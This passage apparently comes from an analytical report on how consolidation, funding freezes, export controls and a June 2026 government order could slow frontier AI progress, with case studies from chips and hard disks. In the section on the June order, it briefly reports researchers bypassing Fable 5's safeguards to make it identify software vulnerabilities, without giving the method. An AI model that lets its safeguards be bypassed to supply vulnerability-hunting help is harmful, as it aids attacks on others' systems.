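This is a real risk for any shock in 2027, because progress seems to have sped up in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits a line with one bend to OpenAI's record of pretraining loss. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If a shock halved the new rate, the loss would still fall about three and a half times as fast as it did before the bend.

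ECI scores have the same problem. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November 2026 was well above Epoch AI's September trend. If progress had stopped then, the trend line would not have caught up with the best score until about April 2027, and the lower edge of its 90% range would not have done so until about August.

An observer can reduce this problem by recording two baselines before the shock, one from the long-term trend of 14 points a year and one from the latest year's pace of 20. If the pace after the shock falls below both, the evidence for a slowdown is good. If it falls below only the steeper baseline, the shock may have slowed the frontier, or the latest year may have included a one-off jump. In that case, the observer should report a possible slowdown and wait for more records.

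### Survivors may hold models back

With fewer rivals, a developer has less reason to release its best model quickly. It may prefer to use the model for its own research, or to sell a weaker version that competitors will learn less from. Model releases would then slow while internal progress continued.

In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected developers to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected a public release. Participants also saw pressures against secrecy, including the need for revenue, leaks and a culture of boasting about new capabilities. These pressures would probably remain after a consolidation, particularly for developers with large computing bills.

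A fall in the pace of releases still counts as a slowdown, but the observer should check whether research has slowed too. If the compute row shows survivors' compute growing as fast as before while releases slow down, they may be holding models back, though they may also be using the chips to serve customers. A longer delay between a model's first internal use and its release would be another clue. Some delay is normal, since *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) observes that Anthropic apparently used Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5.

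Developers could settle whether they are holding models back by publishing measurements of unreleased models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers compare their models by pretraining loss, and included an internal model in OpenAI's figures. Anthropic's chief science officer followed on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which gives Anthropic's loss curve. If both companies' curves kept falling quickly after a shock while public scores stalled, that would be strong evidence that developers were holding models back.

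Flat loss curves would be harder to interpret. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Developers could therefore make more than a year's progress with no improvement in loss. They also choose when to publish, and a developer that is hiding its best model has little reason to reveal that model's loss.

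### A consolidation may slow progress years later

When a developer leaves, its rivals can take over its chips at once, but its unfinished research may be lost. Whether that loss matters depends on what limits progress. In the model from Whitfill and colleagues, only compute limits progress, so a sale that keeps all the chips in research causes no lasting slowdown. If progress also depends on separate teams trying different ideas, the slowdown from losing one appears only when its ideas would have reached a released model.

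The effects of a shock could take years to appear. In a comment on the forum LessWrong (*gw's Shortform*), gw (2026) argues that OpenAI's pretraining improved sharply in 2026 because two years of research produced results all at the same time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model known as Spud in similar terms. If this is right, the breakup of a team in early 2027 might make the models of 2029 worse than they would have been, long after most observers had stopped looking for effects of the shock.

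The January 2030 check is meant to catch such losses, but it can't do so reliably. Other shocks and new methods will have come along by then, and nobody will know what the missing team would have found. An observer can at least record what each departing developer was working on and whether anyone continued it. The loss is probably smaller when a developer's methods were much the same as its rivals' than when it was trying something different.

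### Comparing developers by how they are funded

Even a clear fall in the pace after a shock may have another cause, because compute growth at the leading developers may slow within a few years anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic had roughly a fifth of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would have about 80% within five years and could no longer outgrow it by much. Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. In their projection, this slowdown delays AI systems that succeed at month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. A fall in the pace in 2028 could therefore come from slower compute growth or from a shock the year before.

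Comparing two groups of developers can help distinguish a funding freeze from a chip shortage. A freeze should hurt OpenAI and Anthropic, which depend heavily on outside investors, more than the labs that Google and Meta fund. Todd points out that AI companies' share prices could crash without much of a fall in investment, especially by the large cloud companies. A chip shortage should hurt both groups.

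The calculation subtracts one group's change from the other's:

effect of the shock = change in the outside-funded pace − change in the parent-funded pace

Suppose the best score among outside-funded developers rose by 15 points in the year before a funding freeze and 6 in the year after, a change of −9. The best score among parent-funded developers rose by 14 points and then 11, a change of −3. The estimated effect of the freeze is −9 − (−3) = −6 points a year. The freeze would account for two thirds of the outside-funded developers' slowdown, and something that affected both groups would account for the rest.

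Real scores are too irregular for this to work well over a single year. The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare the best model from OpenAI or Anthropic with the best from Google or Meta.

| Twelve months to | Rise in best outside-funded score | Rise in best parent-funded score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 3.1 |
| 1 December 2025 | 13.7 | 20.4 | −6.7 |

Moving the dates by three months changes the difference by almost 10 points, which is more than the effect in the invented example. OpenAI's first reasoning models came out in September 2024, between the two starting dates, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025, between the two end dates. An observer should therefore average the difference over many dates, or compare a measure that doesn't jump with each release.

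Compute growth and exits are better for this purpose. If the compute used by OpenAI and Anthropic stopped growing after a funding freeze while Google's and Meta's kept growing at the old rate, the freeze would be the likely cause. The estimates for Google and Meta are less certain, though, because much of a parent company's compute is not available to its AI laboratory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains.

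A bigger problem is that the two groups depend on each other. Five American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle, own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. All of them except Meta rent out chips on a large scale, and Anthropic is one of Google's customers. If Anthropic could no longer pay, Google could give the chips to its own laboratory. If the parent-funded pace in the example then rose to 17 points instead of falling to 11, the estimated effect would double to −12, even though the outside-funded developers had slowed no more than before. The frontier as a whole might not slow at all, because Google could take the lead.

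The dependence can also make the effect look too small. A cloud company that loses its largest customers loses revenue, and may then cut its own laboratory's budget. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that capital spending was already taking up most of the large cloud companies' operating profits, so they may have little to spare. If both groups slow down for this reason, the subtraction leaves out part of the damage the funding freeze caused.

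Developers can also change groups. Before SpaceX bought it, xAI relied on outside investors and was, according to Epoch AI, the only major independent AI developer that owned most of the compute it used. Now it has a parent company. A shock could cause more such changes, because a developer that runs out of money may sell itself to a richer company. If the observer then moved it to the parent-funded group, that group would look weaker and the outside-funded group would look healthier. Each developer should therefore stay in the group it belonged to the day before the shock.

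The comparison fails when a shock affects both groups equally. If TSMC's factories stopped, all four companies would run short of chips, and the estimated effect would be close to zero even if the shock had caused the whole slowdown. For an export ban, an observer could instead compare developers in the countries it covers with developers elsewhere, regardless of how they are funded.

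## Trying the rule on past shocks

Under the decision rule, a period counts as a consolidation when exits exceed entries and the moving-threshold count stays down for two quarters, and as a slowdown when the best scores fall well below the old trend. Two older industries and four recent AI shocks provide a rough test of the rule. Makers of logic chips and hard disks went through much deeper consolidations than AI has, and economists have studied what happened to progress. Of the four AI shocks, two were too small to detect, and the other two coincided with too many other changes to interpret reliably.

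| Case | Count before and after | Pace before and after | What the rule would have recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge logic chips, about 2000 to 2018 | More than 20 makers, then 3 | Transistor counts kept doubling about every two years; the fall in cost probably slowed | Consolidation within a few years; a slowdown on some measures only |
| Hard disks, 1996 to 2016 | About 12 makers, then 3 | Recording density grew more slowly in the 2010s | Consolidation; probably a slowdown, with several possible causes |
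| Funding downturn, 2022 to 2023 | No clear exits, several entries | 8.3 index points a year until April 2024, then 15.5 | A slowdown in September 2023, probably a false alarm |
| Chip export controls on China, from October 2022 | Leaders all American since 2023; China gained developers, then lost some | As above at the frontier; no Chinese baseline from before the controls | No consolidation; no usable reading of China's pace |
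| US order against two Anthropic models, June 2026 | 4, then 4 | About 14 points a year on the long trend, and faster by November | Nothing |
| Anthropic's training delay, November 2026 | 3, then 3 | About 20 points in the latest year; no later reading yet | Nothing yet |

### Makers of leading-edge logic chips

A maker of logic chips, which perform calculations rather than store data as memory chips do, is at the leading edge if it produces the newest generation. The boundary therefore moves with the technology, much like a moving compute threshold. More than twenty companies qualified around 2000. In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its newest process, 7nm, which left only TSMC, Samsung and Intel at the leading edge, according to Communications of the ACM.

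The number of makers fell from more than twenty to three, a net loss of at least 18, or about one a year. No single year had to look unusual, so anyone testing each year's exits against the average could have missed the loss of most of the industry. The decision rule would have caught it because it compares the count with a fixed starting level. A new generation arrived about every two years, and the count fell when makers skipped one, so the rule would have recorded a consolidation within a few years of 2000.

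Transistor density kept rising through the consolidation without slowing. Bown and Wang (2024) report that the number of transistors on a chip doubled roughly every two years for half a century. Each generation typically shrank the smallest feature to about 0.7 of its former width. This roughly halved its area, so twice as many transistors fitted in the same space. At that rate, the number doubles nine times in 18 years, an increase of about 500 times.

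Cost is harder to judge. Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2023) explains that the cost of making a chip once depended little on how many transistors it held. If a chip costs the same after two years and holds twice as many, the cost per transistor falls by 29% a year. If the new chip costs twice as much, the cost per transistor doesn't fall, although density has doubled. The review said the decline in cost per transistor was nearing its end. Flamm (2017), in *Has Moore's Law Been Repealed?*, saw signs that it had already slowed. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School told Communications of the ACM that some people said the cost per transistor had begun to rise at 14nm or even 22nm.

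Official prices suggested a much earlier and larger slowdown. Postrel, a journalist, gives the annual falls in the US producer price index for the chips in personal computers. The last column converts them into halving times.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for the price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 to 2004 | 48% | 13 months |
| 2004 to 2008 | 29% | 2 years |
| 2008 to 2013 | 8% | 8 years |

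An observer who used this index would have recorded a severe slowdown while the number of makers was falling, and might have blamed the consolidation. But engineering measures of the same chips showed no slowdown in improvement. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argue that Intel's pricing explains much of the discrepancy. The official index tracks each chip's price over time, and during the 2000s Intel began to hold a chip's price much steadier over its life, even as better chips came out.

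Suppose Intel sells a chip for $300, then introduces one that is twice as fast for the same price, without changing the price of the old one. The official index records no fall, but a buyer now pays half as much per unit of performance. Byrne and colleagues prefer a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on performance and would record the 50% fall. The official index was a poor measure of technical progress, and at least part of the slowdown it showed came from a change in how Intel, the dominant company, set its prices.

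*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2017) notes that private data on chip prices are getting worse, probably because the industry has consolidated. AI has a similar problem because leading developers now publish less about their training runs, and each one that dropped out of the frontier would leave fewer sources to compare.

Even if cost declines did slow, the loss of competitors may not be the reason. Zhuo and Tiew's *Industrial Policy and High-Tech Manufacturing* puts the cost of a leading-edge plant at under $1 billion before the 2000s, about $5 billion in the 2010s and over $10 billion in the 2020s. Some layers inside transistors were by then only a few atoms thick, and chipmakers printed circuits with the same wavelength of light for years because moving to a shorter one was so difficult. Van Gerven's *The wars at the leading edge have begun* describes how the investment and skill required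 drove out all but three makers. The same difficulties would have raised the cost of each transistor even if no maker had left.

Two think tanks disagree about the direction of causation. The American Economic Liberties Project (2024) blames business practices and policy rather than economies of scale. It reports that acquisitions have cut the number of independent US chip firms by more than 40% since 2010, and that innovation fell as profits rose. Its main comparison is with memory chips, which need similar investment but have a fiercely competitive market. Responding to this kind of argument, the International Center for Law & Economics (2026) argues that companies grow and form partnerships because they have to finance plants costing $10 billion to $20 billion. In its view, breaking them up would slow innovation and leave fewer companies able to compete.

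The 40% figure covers US chip firms in general, so it is weak evidence about the fall from more than twenty leading-edge makers to three. The memory comparison is also weaker than it looks, because three companies make most of the world's main type of memory chip. It suggests that three rivals can compete hard. Paolo Gargini, who leads the industry's technology roadmap, likewise told Communications of the ACM that two leading-edge suppliers are sufficient and three are "great", and that GlobalFoundries had been doing nothing special. Shih was less sure that fewer competitors would push the frontier as hard, but thought that TSMC was responding less to GlobalFoundries than to China's efforts to catch up, which a count of leading-edge companies doesn't include.

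### Hard-disk makers

The hard-disk industry offers better evidence about mergers, because economists have modelled what would have happened without them. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2020) studies the two decades to 2016, in which a dozen makers consolidated into three. In the last mergers, in 2011 and 2012, Seagate bought Samsung's disk business and Western Digital bought Hitachi's. Both deals had closed by March 2012, so a rule that started with a count of five makers would have recorded a consolidation by that autumn.

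A test of exit rates would again have been less useful. Nine net exits in 20 years average 0.45 a year. At that rate, the chance of two or more exits in any given year is about 8%, but the chance of at least one such year in 20 is about 80%. So the drop from five makers to three, though important, was not strong evidence of a shock.

Igami and Uetake modelled firms' decisions to merge, invest and leave because those decisions depend partly on what firms expect their rivals to do, so comparing innovation before and after each merger would not show the merger's effect. In their model, a randomly selected firm can leave, carry on as before, invest in better technology or offer to buy a rival. New firms can also enter. Each firm weighs its current profit against the expected value of what may follow.

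Because firms in the model move one at a time, it gives one prediction for each situation. If they all moved at once, the same situation could have several outcomes, and the researchers would not know which one to compare with the data. The researchers look for the costs of investing, merging and entering that best explain what the real companies did. They can then rerun the industry's history under a different merger policy.

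The model trades off several effects of mergers, which Igami (2019) sets out in a lecture. A merger reduces competition, but it can make the combined firm more productive. It also changes the remaining firms' incentive to innovate, though theory alone can't show whether that incentive rises or falls. Even before any merger takes place, a permissive policy gives firms more reason to enter the industry and invest, because they know they could one day sell themselves to a rival. Blocking mergers therefore protects competition among existing firms but can discourage new ones.

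Igami and Uetake found that innovation rises with the number of firms while there are only a few, then stays roughly level as more are added. This pattern varied with the date and with how productive each firm was. According to Igami's summary of the work, their simulations suggest that the usual rule of thumb, which stops mergers once there are three or fewer firms, is about right.

If frontier AI had a similar plateau, a fall from six developers to four might hardly affect the pace, while a fall from three to two could matter a great deal. But it is uncertain where the plateau ends. In a 2016 draft of the same paper, Igami and Uetake concluded that regulators should stop mergers at five or fewer firms. These thresholds also come from weighing benefits to customers and companies, so they don't directly show where innovation slows. Hard disks are also much more standardised than AI models,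 and the hard disk industry was already mature.

Recording density, the amount of data that fits on a given area of disk, grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s. The rule would probably have recorded both the consolidation and the slowdown, but it could not have shown that one caused the other, because other events could also have slowed progress. Floods in Thailand stopped production at several important factories in October 2011, just as the last mergers were going through. Engineers were also approaching limits on how small a magnetic bit can be, and flash memory was taking customers away from hard disks.

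The choice of measure matters here too. *Mergers and Innovation* (Bennato, Davies and colleagues, 2018) studied the consolidation from five makers to three, measuring effort by research spending and patents, and results by new products and their cost to users. A company can increase its effort and get less from it, or combine two laboratories and get the same results for less money. Growth in AI compute, like research spending, measures only effort.

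### The funding downturn of 2022–2023

Starting in March 2022, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero to more than 5%. Global venture funding fell by more than half between 2021 and 2023. This was a shock to technology start-ups, and one might have expected frontier developers to suffer.

In Kumar and Manning's data, the number of new models near the largest training run fell from 19 in 2021 to 11 in 2023. GPT-4's much larger training run probably explains part of the fall, because it raised the moving threshold. The rule would not have recorded a consolidation in these years, although someone relying on this series could have announced one. No frontier developer clearly left, while Inflection and xAI began training large models, so exits did not exceed entries.

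The slowdown half of the rule would have done worse. GPT-4 held the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for almost a year from March 2023. Epoch AI later estimated that the trend rose 8.3 points a year during that period. If GPT-4 started on the trend, it would have been 4.4 points below it after a little over six months, and the rule would have recorded a slowdown in late September 2023.

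A lack of funding probably did not cause that pause. The largest developers did not depend on ordinary venture capital. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Amazon committed up to $4 billion to Anthropic that September. Sales of AI chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, when a funding freeze should have made them fall. The pace of the frontier then nearly doubled in 2024, when a lack of money in 2022 and 2023 should have slowed it most.

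The pause may also be partly an artefact of GPT-4 Turbo's missing score. GPT-4's own score is uncertain, with an interval from 118.6 to 130.4 in Epoch AI's data. If GPT-4 was well above the trend when it came out, a long wait for the next record would have been natural. The series that produced the 8.3-point estimate starts in December 2021, so it contains almost nothing from before interest rates began to rise.

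An observer with the chip data should therefore not have blamed the downturn, even if the rule had raised an alarm. Linking a slowdown to a shock requires a plausible path from one to the other, and the money and chips kept reaching the developers that mattered.

### Chip export controls on China

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by selling slightly weaker chips there, until new rules a year later covered those too. The shock therefore came in stages, and Chinese developers had time to buy chips before each one.

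The controls did not visibly slow the frontier, whose pace rose in 2024. They also could not have removed a leader from the count, because all the leaders since 2023 have been American. Any direct effect should show up among Chinese developers, whose count and pace therefore need to be tracked separately.

The number of Chinese developers rose at first, with DeepSeek, Moonshot, 01.AI and Baichuan all starting in 2023, after the first export controls. It fell later, when 01.AI gave up very large models in January 2025 and Baichuan turned towards medicine. An observer who started the count in October 2022 would have seen more entries than exits, so the rule would not have recorded a consolidation. If the observer had started in early 2024, when all four were training models, the same departures could have looked like one. The count has to start on the date of the shock, because otherwise observers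 could choose a starting date that produces the result they prefer.

The cause is also doubtful because 01.AI made its decision 27 months after the first controls. By then Alibaba and DeepSeek were giving away strong models, which made it harder for a smaller company to justify training its own. A price war among Chinese developers had also cut what each could earn. Scarce chips probably made these problems worse, but we can't tell from the register by how much.

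Lag is the most direct measure of pace for this group, but the average of seven months hides large swings. Epoch AI's scores from the second half of 2025 show how uneven the gap can be:

| Model | Released, 2025 | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking | 25 July | 145.3 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 7 August | 150.0 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | 24 September | 145.3 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November | 145.1 |
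| Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November | 154.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December | 144.6 |

Three Chinese flagships in a row failed to improve clearly on Alibaba's July model, while the frontier rose by four points between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, so the gap grew from 4.7 points to 8.7. This increase isn't enough to show that the controls had finally taken effect, because the intervals around the Chinese scores are wide, and in June 2026 Alibaba was again within five points of the leader on the Artificial Analysis index.

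Over a longer period, the data do rule out a very large relative slowdown, such as Chinese developers moving at half the frontier's pace. The frontier rose by 28.2 points in the 32 months between GPT-4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and Chinese developers ended that period 8.7 points behind. They would have gained 19.5 points, or about 70% of the frontier's gain, if they had started level with GPT-4, and more if they had started behind it.

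That calculation can't show how fast Chinese developers would have moved with unlimited chips. Comparing them with developers elsewhere would require Chinese scores from before October 2022, but the lag series starts in 2023. Distillation is another complication, since it can keep a developer's scores up while its own research falls behind.

Training compute gives a stronger hint. Epoch AI's estimates for the Chinese models Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 are all between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its estimates for the American models GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative, but they are about 14 and 100 times the largest of these. We would expect a shortage of chips to produce a gap like this. But Chinese developers also have much less revenue, so a shortage of money could have produced a similar gap without any controls.

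### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order suspending access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available.

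The order followed a report in which Amazon researchers described bypassing Fable 5's safeguards and getting it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that a new safety filter blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after Anthropic withdrew it.

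Nineteen days is far too short for the rule to detect a change. Even if all progress had stopped for that long, a frontier rising by 15 points a year would have ended up only 0.8 points lower than expected, while the uncertainty on a single score is up to 4.4 points. At the usual rate of new records, any 19-day period had a 70% chance of containing none. The best score among models still on sale also hardly changed, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was less than a point behind Fable 5 on the ECI.

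The withdrawal of Fable 5 could have raised the gap count. Its lead of nearly five points on the Artificial Analysis index had probably pushed some rivals out of the five-point band. Without it, the best available model was Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, and the table returned to roughly its 7 June state, with four developers inside the band. An observer who counted only models on sale might have concluded that a government ban had increased competition. Keeping a scored model in the record after its withdrawal avoids this error.

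Fable 5 still held the ECI record on 1 September, but other evidence from that period points against a delayed effect of the order. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and could see its unreleased models. By November, the released frontier was also above its earlier trend.

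A longer order might have disrupted Anthropic's research more than it changed the leaderboard. The order covered foreign employees, so some of Anthropic's researchers could not use its best model. Months of this could have slowed work on later models, but the scores would have reflected the delay only once those models came out. Even then, the frontier would have slowed only if progress at rivals had not made up for the loss. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead with an Anthropic model by 9 September, so the top score on that date would have been the same without Anthropic.

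### Anthropic's training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced a delay of at least six weeks in Anthropic's pretraining, from November to January. The stated purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. No incident had prompted the decision, according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

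In the same passage, Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low.

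The two views are compatible because they concern different things. Six weeks is more than a third of a four-month lead, so the delay could easily change which company is first. It has much less effect on when the field reaches a given capability, since Anthropic's other research continues and its rivals have not stopped. The postponed run can also use better methods found during the six weeks.

Lifland also gives modelled delays for other measures. A waiting period stops a developer from using a new model for AI research until some time after it is ready. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. The last column shows how much progress each delay represents if the ECI frontier rises by 15 points a year.

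| Measure | Median delay, and to what | ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days, dangerous capabilities | 0.1 |
| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks, full automation of AI research | 0.6 |
| The same | About 4 weeks, automation of nearly all white-collar work | 1.2 |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months, full automation of AI research | 2.5 |
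| The same | 3.5 to 5 months, automation of nearly all white-collar work | 4.4 to 6.3 |

Only the last delay would reach the 4.4 points that the rule requires. The forecasts assume that progress accelerates as AI takes over more of the research, in which case each week of delay would be worth more points than the table shows. The forecasts are also medians of very wide distributions. Still, the pretraining delay would fall below the threshold even if the model were off by a factor of ten.

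The count has not changed either. Anthropic is still training models, so the register should record a postponement rather than an exit. If the delayed run starts in January 2027 and takes six months to reach the public, its model will come out around July instead of late May. Anthropic could drop out of the five-point band before then if its rivals release first, but the two-quarter wait should keep it in the count.

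An observer who sees a weaker Anthropic model in 2027 will struggle to find the cause. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. That move could affect later models more than a six-week wait would, and it would not appear in any count of developers or chips.

### No severe credit shock so far

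None of these AI cases was a severe credit shock that hit several frontier developers at once. The downturn of 2022 and 2023 hurt start-ups, but investors kept funding the leaders. The export controls restricted chips in one country. The June order and the training delay each affected one developer for a few weeks, and neither threatened that developer's finances.

The older industries show that deep consolidation can happen while technical progress continues, but theirs took about two decades, and rising costs and physical limits contributed throughout. A credit shock could force several sales within a few months, before anyone could tell whether the pace had changed. The rule's main thresholds, such as two quarters for the count and 4.4 points for the scores, are untested in that situation.

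The calm of 2023 is also a poor guide to how a similar downturn would go now, because frontier developers need far more money. Amazon's commitment of up to $4 billion would cover about nine years of Anthropic's compute spending at the 2023 rate, but about five weeks at the rate of the third quarter of 2026.
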